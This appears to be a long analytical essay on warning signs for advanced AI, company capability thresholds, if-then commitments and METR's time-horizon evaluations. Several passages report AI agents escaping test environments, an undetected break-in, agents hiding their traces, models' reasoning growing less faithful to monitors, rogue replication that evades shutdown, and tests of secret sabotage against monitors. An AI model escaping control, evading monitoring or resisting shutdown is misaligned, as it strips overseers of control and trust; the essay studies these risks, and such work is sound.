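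His AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors "and more". In 2025 Google researchers published a trial of AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text. Specialists rated its consultations above those of primary-care physicians on most measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. The patients were actors, and the physicians had to type, which is not how they normally work. So an AI could already interview patients, at least in simulation. The phrase "and more" leaves unclear what else it would have to do to count as a doctor.

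Etzioni's remaining canary was a program that formulates its own learning problems. He thought it was probably the most interesting canary, and his Stanford interviewer, John Etchemendy, called it the best. Etzioni considered "machine learning" a misnomer because people choose the problem, label the data and define what counts as an error, leaving only the last step to the machine. He compared this to baby penguins, which don't fish but eat what their parents regurgitate. The LessWrong critic agreed that such a program would be a real warning sign and that it probably wouldn't appear within ten years.

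One of Etzioni's warning signs, AI setting up learning problems, may already have appeared. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading that research presumably includes setting up many learning problems. But Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions in mathematics. Etzioni's definition covers both setting up a learning problem and wanting to learn something, which he illustrated with a teenager who wants to drive in order to be independent. AI now does much of the work when someone gives it a goal. It is unclear whether AI ever supplies the goal itself, and it is hard to see what an outsider could observe that would settle the question.

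One canary has therefore clearly collapsed, and whether each of the other three has depends on how one reads its definition. Etzioni has not become a doomer. In an October 2026 column in *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) described a debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark. They disagreed about whether a break-out by OpenAI's agents that summer was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and that an AI system should have no more access than its task requires. In 2020 Etzioni was content to leave off-switches until a canary collapsed, but he already wants limits on access, which are much the same kind of precaution.

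### "Ample time"

Etzioni's reassurance depends on the third premise, which he did not argue for. He had asked what would alert us that superintelligence was "around the corner", and a sign that it is near can hardly also guarantee a long wait. *Response to Oren Etzioni* makes this objection and compares his position to cutting the budget for disease control until a local epidemic has begun. It also doubts that preparation would consist of only a few off-switches and red lines. A commenter added that some knowledge, such as which lines of research lead to AI that people can use safely, is useful only if it comes very early.

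The premise is easier to examine with three quantities. Let L be the time between a canary's death and human-level AI, R the time people take to agree that the canary has died, and P the time they then need to prepare. Waiting for the canary is safe only if

L > R + P.

Etzioni did not estimate how long before the danger his warning signs would appear, how long people would take to agree that one had appeared, or how long preparation would take. If agreement takes three years and preparation takes ten, a sign must appear more than thirteen years before the danger. Agreement is evidently not quick, since people can still argue about three of his signs.

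In his favour, the conversation warning sign had appeared by 2023, and in December 2026 no AI yet matches people at everything, so L, the time between the two, was at least three years in that case. But three years were not ample if the insiders who spoke to Mills are right that the strongest internal models are difficult or impossible to contain.

Etzioni anticipated the argument that we should prepare anyway because so much is at stake, and likened it to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should act as if God exists because hell, however improbable, would be infinitely bad. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands action on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the LessWrong reply points out that people wear seatbelts and insure their houses against events much less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI. Someone who gives the third premise a 10% chance of being false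 is worried about an ordinary, fairly large risk, so the comparison to Pascal's wager does not apply to them.

### Choosing canaries systematically

Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) instead proposed a procedure for finding them. They look for abilities that make many others possible, whether or not those abilities are impressive in themselves.

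Cremer and Whittlestone's procedure starts with interviews. They recommend asking machine-learning researchers what their everyday methods cannot do, rather than which milestones lead to human-level AI, which is outside their expertise. They also recommend asking psychologists which human capacities machines seem to lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal map of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and the bottlenecks that block progress towards something important.

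They tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant work. Cremer had already asked 25 experts, from fields including computer science and neuroscience, what kept machine learning from achieving it. She and Whittlestone then drew the map by themselves, so they offer it as an illustration and not as a finding. In one chain, a system that can handle abstract concepts becomes able to account for things it cannot observe, and from there to reason about causes. Three canaries emerged from the map:

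- representations that keep separate things separate and allow "variable-binding", roughly what we do when we let *x* stand for one number and then another;
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had concluded earlier;
- the ability to posit unobservable things, such as other people's intentions.

The map has the merit of being specific enough to be wrong. It makes mathematical reasoning depend on the first canary, variable-binding. AI has since become extraordinarily good at mathematics, and Patel notes that it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Perhaps variable-binding developed first inside the networks, or perhaps the map was wrong to make mathematics depend on it. We can't easily tell, because the description of this canary includes no test for the ability. Although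 mathematics itself would have been a worse canary in theory, it would have worked better in practice because everyone could see it.

Models may have lacked flexible memory for longer than the other abilities sceptics named. Patel (2026) said in late November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

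Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low bar for calling a milestone a canary, because watching an irrelevant one does little harm compared with missing an important one. They warn that a good map could speed up AI progress by showing developers what to work on. They also admit that their method assumes "some time lag" after a canary milestone is reached, and that progress might be very rapid in some cases. Their procedure makes the choice of canaries more careful, but the claim of "ample time" remains unsupported.

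### LeCun's missing abilities

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, also bases his argument on abilities that AI lacks. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. In later interviews he said that language models lacked four abilities or had them only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. In May 2024 he wrote that before working urgently on how to control AI much smarter than us, we needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat.

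LeCun's comparison with a cat is no use as an indicator, because he didn't say what a system would have to do to overtake one. Cats are better than AI at jumping and worse at algebra. His other sign, a system learning to drive with 20 hours of practice, is much better because anyone could run the test. It is also much stricter than Etzioni's canary, since a Waymo car that needed millions of miles of driving data counts towards Etzioni's sign but took far too much practice to count towards LeCun's.

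One of LeCun's claims has already turned out to be false. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which makes it hard to maintain that it reasons only primitively.

LeCun's strongest remaining point is about the physical world. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize writers who called doom unfalsifiable, expects AI to control robots well enough by next year to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that is still a forecast, LeCun had a point about robots, though it may no longer hold by next year. He was evidently still acting on his diagnosis when he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a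 company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

### "Normal technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on what AI can do than on how slowly societies adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it.

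In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from a laboratory result to a changed economy into stages, each with its own measure. Benchmarks track new methods, and "uplift" studies, which compare people's work with and without AI, track products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track how society adapts. A model that passes the bar exam has succeeded only at the first stage, since "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." This suggests that we should look for signs of upheaval in the later measures rather than in benchmark records. That is sensible for job losses, but less so for a danger that could arise inside an AI company before it sells anything.

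Narayanan and Kapoor make their thesis hard to check. They say *AI as Normal Technology* states a worldview rather than defending a proposition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that its core is a causal framework rather than any specific impact, and call it "a very weak claim". Such a weak claim is compatible with almost anything. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the future Narayanan foresees, in which machines increasingly take over people's work, would be highly abnormal.

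"AI as Normal Technology" rejects "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easy to score, but the persuasion prediction isn't, because if an AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers, we would still have to decide whether the donors had acted against their interests or were glad to give.

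After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explained where they had gone wrong, more fully than most sceptics do. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI might improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, where they now think urgent action is warranted.

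But these sceptics think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The limited harm is fair evidence, since a direct jump from harmless to catastrophic AI would not have produced a summer of smaller incidents. We can infer little from the agents' poor concealment, because we know only about those that were caught, and clumsy agents are the easiest to catch. Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in, which adds to the concern about what a careful agent could conceal.

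### The missing fire alarm

Sceptics who name warning signs assume that people will recognise them. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this assumption in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, where general intelligence means roughly the full range of human abilities. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one person in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and that the alarm's main purpose is to let everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so that nobody looks foolish for leaving.

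Yudkowsky thought that no event would serve as a fire alarm for general AI. Experts have no agreed picture of what the last years before it would look like, and even inventors misjudge their own field. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom thought general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them offered a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which AI reached in about three years. Scott Alexander has argued that warning signs stop seeming frightening once they appear.

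Yudkowsky's claim can't be disproved if it is read strictly, since a single dissenter is enough to show that not everyone accepts an alarm. A fairer test is whether any event has led most informed people to change their minds together, in public, and accept that it is time to act.

The events of November 2026 have come closest to the warning signs that sceptics named. Early that month, METR reported after three months inside Anthropic that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Many people then brought their forecasts forward, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Paul Christiano warned of a meaningful risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *‘I was seriously wrong’*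 (Croxton, 2026), an article in a defence magazine, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, gave general AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November he wrote that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's report, but progress in mathematics was also an important reason. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. One won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the Millennium Prize problem followed in 2026.

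None of the abilities whose absence had made him sceptical had arrived, but he changed his mind about whether they matter. He still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, and he concedes that their progress in mathematics has favoured proofs and counterexamples over new theories. An AI that works through conjectures is of limited use to mathematicians, because they want understanding. But AI companies mostly want methods that work, and he thinks persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may be enough to find them. Treating the arrival of missing abilities as a warning sign assumes that the danger requires them. If that assumption is wrong, the danger could arrive without any of these signs appearing.

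Mowshowitz complains that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier. He asks whether they really needed to hear from three people at METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Yudkowsky would predict more or less this behaviour from people who had seen the warning signs but were waiting for social permission to react. A more charitable explanation is that AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their pace, so confirmation by an outsider is real evidence and not just social cover.

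Other writers do not all agree. In September, after the first public warnings by Anthropic staff, Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In November, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that an intelligence explosion was the right thing to discuss. Williams (2026), writing about the limits of responsible scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argued that people could no longer dismiss talk of imminent superintelligence as the ramblings of charlatans. Mowshowitz himself worries that some people are now overreacting.

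So far Yudkowsky has been right that there would be no agreed alarm. He seems less right about embarrassment, because well-known people have publicly changed their minds within weeks of one another and do not seem to have suffered for it. Agreement on the odds may also be less necessary than he supposed. In the debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that society needs a sensible plan at either figure. These are the views of only two people, but Erdil had co-written the case against doom.

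## Capability thresholds written by AI companies

Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree on the need for a plan because a plan doesn't have to assume a date. In 2024 Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described one form such a plan could take, the if-then commitment. A developer promises that if an AI model has capability X, protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. Karnofsky thinks this could appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because those who expect X soon can expect important protections soon, while those who think X is distant or impossible can expect the commitment to require little more than testing. If-then commitments also improve on Etzioni's canaries, because developers have to finish preparing by the time the warning sign appears, whereas Etzioni would have let them start then.

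Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What a company promises

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. For his example of the novice who wants a chemical or biological weapon, he suggests in his notes that the novice might have $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%. Y consists of two protections. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting weapons advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as it approached the tripwire.

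Most evaluations use tasks easier than the real one, so they can show that a model is far from the tripwire but not that the model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by applying the protections once the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

Someone then has to check that the company ran the tests properly and kept its commitments. Karnofsky expects this to require outside auditors and eventually regulation, because voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Early commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a rival without such a commitment is close to building a more capable model. Each company has a good reason to want that clause, but if they all have it, one reckless rival can release all of them from their commitments. Since its February rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible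 Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

### How to choose a tripwire

By late 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published thresholds, with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good one:

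- A plausible threat model connects the capability to a risk that society does not already face.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could take difficult protections. If cheap ones would do, developers can simply adopt them.
- Without those protections, the potential damage is very high.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

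He defined very high damage as a "nontrivial likelihood" of losses above $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of losses above $10 billion. These phrases don't specify exact probabilities. If they mean 1% and 10%, either condition implies an expected loss of at least $1 billion. If they mean 5% and 50%, it is at least $5 billion. The estimate also has to account for how people would respond once they saw the danger. AI that commits large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their fraud detection after the early incidents.

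Karnofsky thought that six capabilities plausibly met the criteria:

- advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- enabling moderately resourced state weapons programmes to match a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023;
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable new software flaws or ways to exploit them;
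- dramatically lowering the cost of professional persuasion, such as the cost per vote changed;
- doing all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerating AI progress compared with 2022–2024.

He considers the case for the two cyber tripwires weaker than for some of the others, because the cost of past breaches is hard to estimate and AI that finds flaws in software also helps people fix them. He chose the persuasion tripwire partly because researchers can measure persuasion, by running a randomised trial that compares professional campaigners using AI with television advertising or canvassing. He also mentions a worse danger, an AI that manipulates a company's own employees into removing its safeguards, and regards cheap persuasion as a possible early sign of it. But an AI that works with the same few engineers every day could learn to manipulate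 them before it can sway voters cheaply.

### Easy tests and the hardest test

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest evaluation that people could in principle run within a year or so and use for key decisions. To test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, volunteers without relevant expertise would attempt a safe laboratory task of equal difficulty, some with the model and some without. For state weapons programmes, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. For cyber operations, specialists would use the model to attack organisations that had consented.

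Such tests are slow and expensive. An easier one is useful if a model needs to succeed at it in order to succeed at the limit eval. The reasoning then runs:

tripwire capability → success at the limit eval → success at the easy test

A model that fails the easy test would therefore also fail the limit eval, so it lacks the capability. But passing the easy test doesn't show that a model has the capability, because a model may answer every question in a chemistry exam and still be useless as a laboratory adviser.

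This is why easy tests are reassuring only while models are weak. Suppose that 5% of models have the dangerous capability and that all of those pass an easy test. If 10% of all models pass, the test rules out the capability in the other 90%, and a pass is alarming because it raises the chance that a model has the capability from 5% to 50%. If 90% pass, the test rules out the capability in only 10%, and a pass raises the chance from 5% to only 5.6%. The share of dangerous models would probably rise as models improved, but this test could not detect the increase.

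A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if both inferences hold and the testers got the model's best performance. Karnofsky notes that a success can also mislead if the model has memorised the answers to similar problems.

Success at a limit eval does not prove that a model has the tripwire capability, because a model can do well in a controlled setting without adding much real-world risk. But by then nobody has a harder test to settle the question. Karnofsky concludes that one should "arguably assume a strong possibility" of the capability and act accordingly, for instance by adopting costly protections. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss every success by pointing to a remaining difference between the test and the world, as Larch's chief executive did by citing the power grid's human operators.

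The main objection is that completing a harmless laboratory task may be very different from building a real weapon. Volunteers who complete the task might never obtain the materials for a weapon. The developer would then pay for protections it did not need. However, the hardest test available depends on what people can run in a year. A developer that thinks it is wasting money on protections has a reason to devise a harder test, which is good as long as it keeps the protections in the meantime.

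### How three companies word their thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that AI companies had published. The dangers they covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both in force in December 2025. For OpenAI, the table lists the "High" thresholds, at which the company requires safeguards before release. At the higher "Critical" thresholds, it also requires safeguards during development.

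| Danger | Company | The model can | Measurable | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | How many people succeed in a trial | How much help is significant |
| Biology | OpenAI | give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | The difference from people using the tools of 2021 | How large a difference is meaningful |
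| Biology | Google DeepMind | give actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift on chosen tasks | The expected harm, and what scale is severe |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI | automate whole operations against fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Whether attacks succeed without human help | Which targets and flaws count |
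| Cyberattack | Google DeepMind | help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Uplift on chosen attacks | The expected harm, and what scale is severe |
| AI research | Anthropic | replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5", or contribute to "double the rate of progress" | Costs, and progress on an agreed scale | Whether it could replace everyone, and whether AI caused the doubling |
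| AI research | OpenAI | help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Researchers' output | What such an assistant would have added |
| AI research | Google DeepMind | accelerate AI progress substantially, or do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Costs, and progress on an agreed scale | How much acceleration is substantial |

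The table has no cyberattack row for Anthropic. METR lists cyber operations among the threat models in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the thresholds in version 3.4 concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

The three biology thresholds require different evidence, even though they sound alike. A trial with novices could come close to settling whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold. For Google DeepMind's, the trial would be only one step, because expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage each attack would do. Two analysts could therefore agree on the trial's results and still disagree about whether the model had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold.

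OpenAI compares novices' performance with what they could do using the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these guard against the paradox of the heap, in which no single small increase seems to matter. But they are getting harder to reproduce, because search engines now include AI and volunteers who have used chatbots for years retain what they learned from them.

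Companies can sometimes avoid vague words in their thresholds. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, at which a model could replace one of a "small number" of world-leading specialists for a "well-resourced team". Anthropic explains in footnotes that the small number might be hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent graduates of the best doctoral programmes, and that the weapons could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. There is no such footnote for "significantly" in its threshold for known weapons. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes a model that can use laboratory equipment to carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a dangerous agent "without human intervention". This criterion is easier to check than "meaningful" assistance, but a model would probably meet it later.

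Anthropic gives most detail about automated research. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving in one year what would have taken two. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, which together are equivalent to 9 times the computing power. Two such years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if developers achieve that increase in one year. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

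Anyone applying Anthropic's threshold has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and then decide whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research includes a model that, for several months, cuts the time needed for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would therefore say that its models had crossed its threshold, while OpenAI could say that its models had not met this condition.

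### Rewriting "significantly"

With Karnofsky's example figures, one could replace Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons with something like this:

> Two hundred volunteers with science degrees but no relevant experience attempt a harmless laboratory task that outside experts consider as hard as making a weapon on an agreed list. Each has six months and up to $50,000. Half use the model with its safeguards off, and half use only what was available in 2023. The model crosses the threshold if at least ten people in the group using it finish, and at least twice as many as in the other group.

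An optimist and a pessimist could now agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold, but the test would have drawbacks. The volunteers could spend $10 million, and the company would probably have a newer model by the time they finished. Chance would also affect the result. If the model's users had a true success rate of 8%, at least ten of the hundred would still succeed more than a quarter of the time. If the true rate were 13%, fewer than ten would succeed about one time in seven.

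The greater loss is in scope, because Anthropic's wording covers groups as well as individuals, and people who obtain a weapon as well as those who make one. A model that was useful mainly for obtaining weapons would score low in this trial, as would one that helped with a weapon missing from the list. The word "significantly" lets Anthropic's staff act on evidence that the trial would never collect, such as a worried report from a virologist, but it also lets them dismiss that report. A company could keep the broad wording and also promise to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it meets the numerical condition. The company could not then explain away a bad result, and it could still act on the virologist's report after a good one.

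### The case for numbers and the case against

METR reports that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, put heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes. Magic promised to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on a coding benchmark.

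The argument for a numerical threshold is that outsiders can check it and the company cannot easily reinterpret it afterwards. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers that are "measurable", including at least one that the model has not reached. A benchmark is also quick enough to run on every version of a model, unlike a six-month trial.

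However, a clear numerical threshold can have little to do with danger. No threat model explains why lying 49% of the time would be acceptable but lying 51% of the time would not. The two xAI conditions also concern how a model behaves and whether it refuses, so a model capable of helping to make a weapon could meet both. Meeting them therefore doesn't support an argument that the model is unable to do harm. Magic used its 50% threshold more sensibly, because crossing it led only to further tests, so setting it too low would just waste some effort.

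Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by saying that they offer "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess the risks. This is a good reason for vague wording in a young field, but it becomes less convincing if the wording stays vague as evidence accumulates. Anthropic likewise says that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and admits that they may disagree widely about what makes such an argument good. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Third parties would also have to use judgement, but they would not be trying to release the model themselves.

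### A limit on superintelligence without a number

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they think every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. They propose that the limits should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added, in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), that the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards increases and as human abilities grow.

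The proposal is an if-then commitment that specifies neither the condition nor the response. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman do name a measure and say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its training environment. They may also think that a number from one company would look self-serving. But Karnofsky advised companies in 2024 to make an educated guess and revise it, because they were not waiting for a consensus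 before building more powerful models. A provisional number would at least have given other companies something to dispute.

Their measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes in position *i*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the case for perplexity as a measure a week before the essay appeared. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other AI methods only make use of the intelligence that a model acquires by learning to predict a vast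 amount of text. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), his evidence included four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

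Kaplan also thinks a company could easily evade the cap by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained as capable. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer some measures, but anyone with both companies' data could check his example.

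An outsider's estimate partly supports him. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same perplexity before reinforcement learning. Scores for these models on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as scores for the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and a cap would give companies a new reason to pursue kinds of progress it didn't cover.

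Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Researchers at the safety organisation Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did. A model can therefore be superhuman by this measure without being dangerous, so perplexity does not show where "smarter than people" begins.

Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is more promising because it concerns control directly. It is also awkward for OpenAI, since insiders told Axios that the written reasoning of the most advanced models is already a less reliable guide to what they do. The companies may therefore be close to this threshold or past it, but nobody can tell without a test. Outside testers could, for example, instruct a model to sabotage some work in secret, many times and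 in many ways. A rule could forbid the company to train a stronger model until its monitors catch, say, 95% of the attempts.

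## How a test result becomes "not yet"

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has reached it. When AI companies and outside evaluators conclude that a model has not, they usually rely on an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, whatever its users or the model itself may want. The argument runs:

1. The harm requires a capability C.
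2. Any model with C would pass a test T.
3. This model fails T when properly tested.
4. Therefore it lacks C and cannot cause the harm.

The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, can be only 73% sure that all three are true (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). That doesn't make the model 27% likely to be dangerous, since it may be harmless even if a premise is false.

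In November 2025 METR published an unusually explicit version of the argument in an assessment of OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used a set of software tasks to assess two dangers that it regards as precursors of an AI takeover. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the money and computers it needs to run independently of people, and evades attempts to shut it down.

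### How METR computes a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI's own working time is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people took 4, 6 and 9 hours, the task would count as a 6-hour task, since 6 is the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. These people are new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would probably be quicker. METR then has the AI attempt each task several times, using a scaffold, which is software that gives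 the model tools and lets it work in many steps. Finally it fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks and estimated *h* at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about 30 minutes. Together, these figures imply a β of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 16% on 20-hour tasks. METR tried two tasks of more than 20 hours, one involving a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and the other a text-based adventure game. The model and an early version of it made five attempts at each task between them, and all ten failed. If each attempt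 had a 16% chance of success, all ten would fail about 17% of the time, so the failures are consistent with the curve but add little information beyond it.

A 50% success rate is also an average, so the model's chance of success can vary from task to task. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting a model try again therefore helps with only some tasks.

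### A claim with a date

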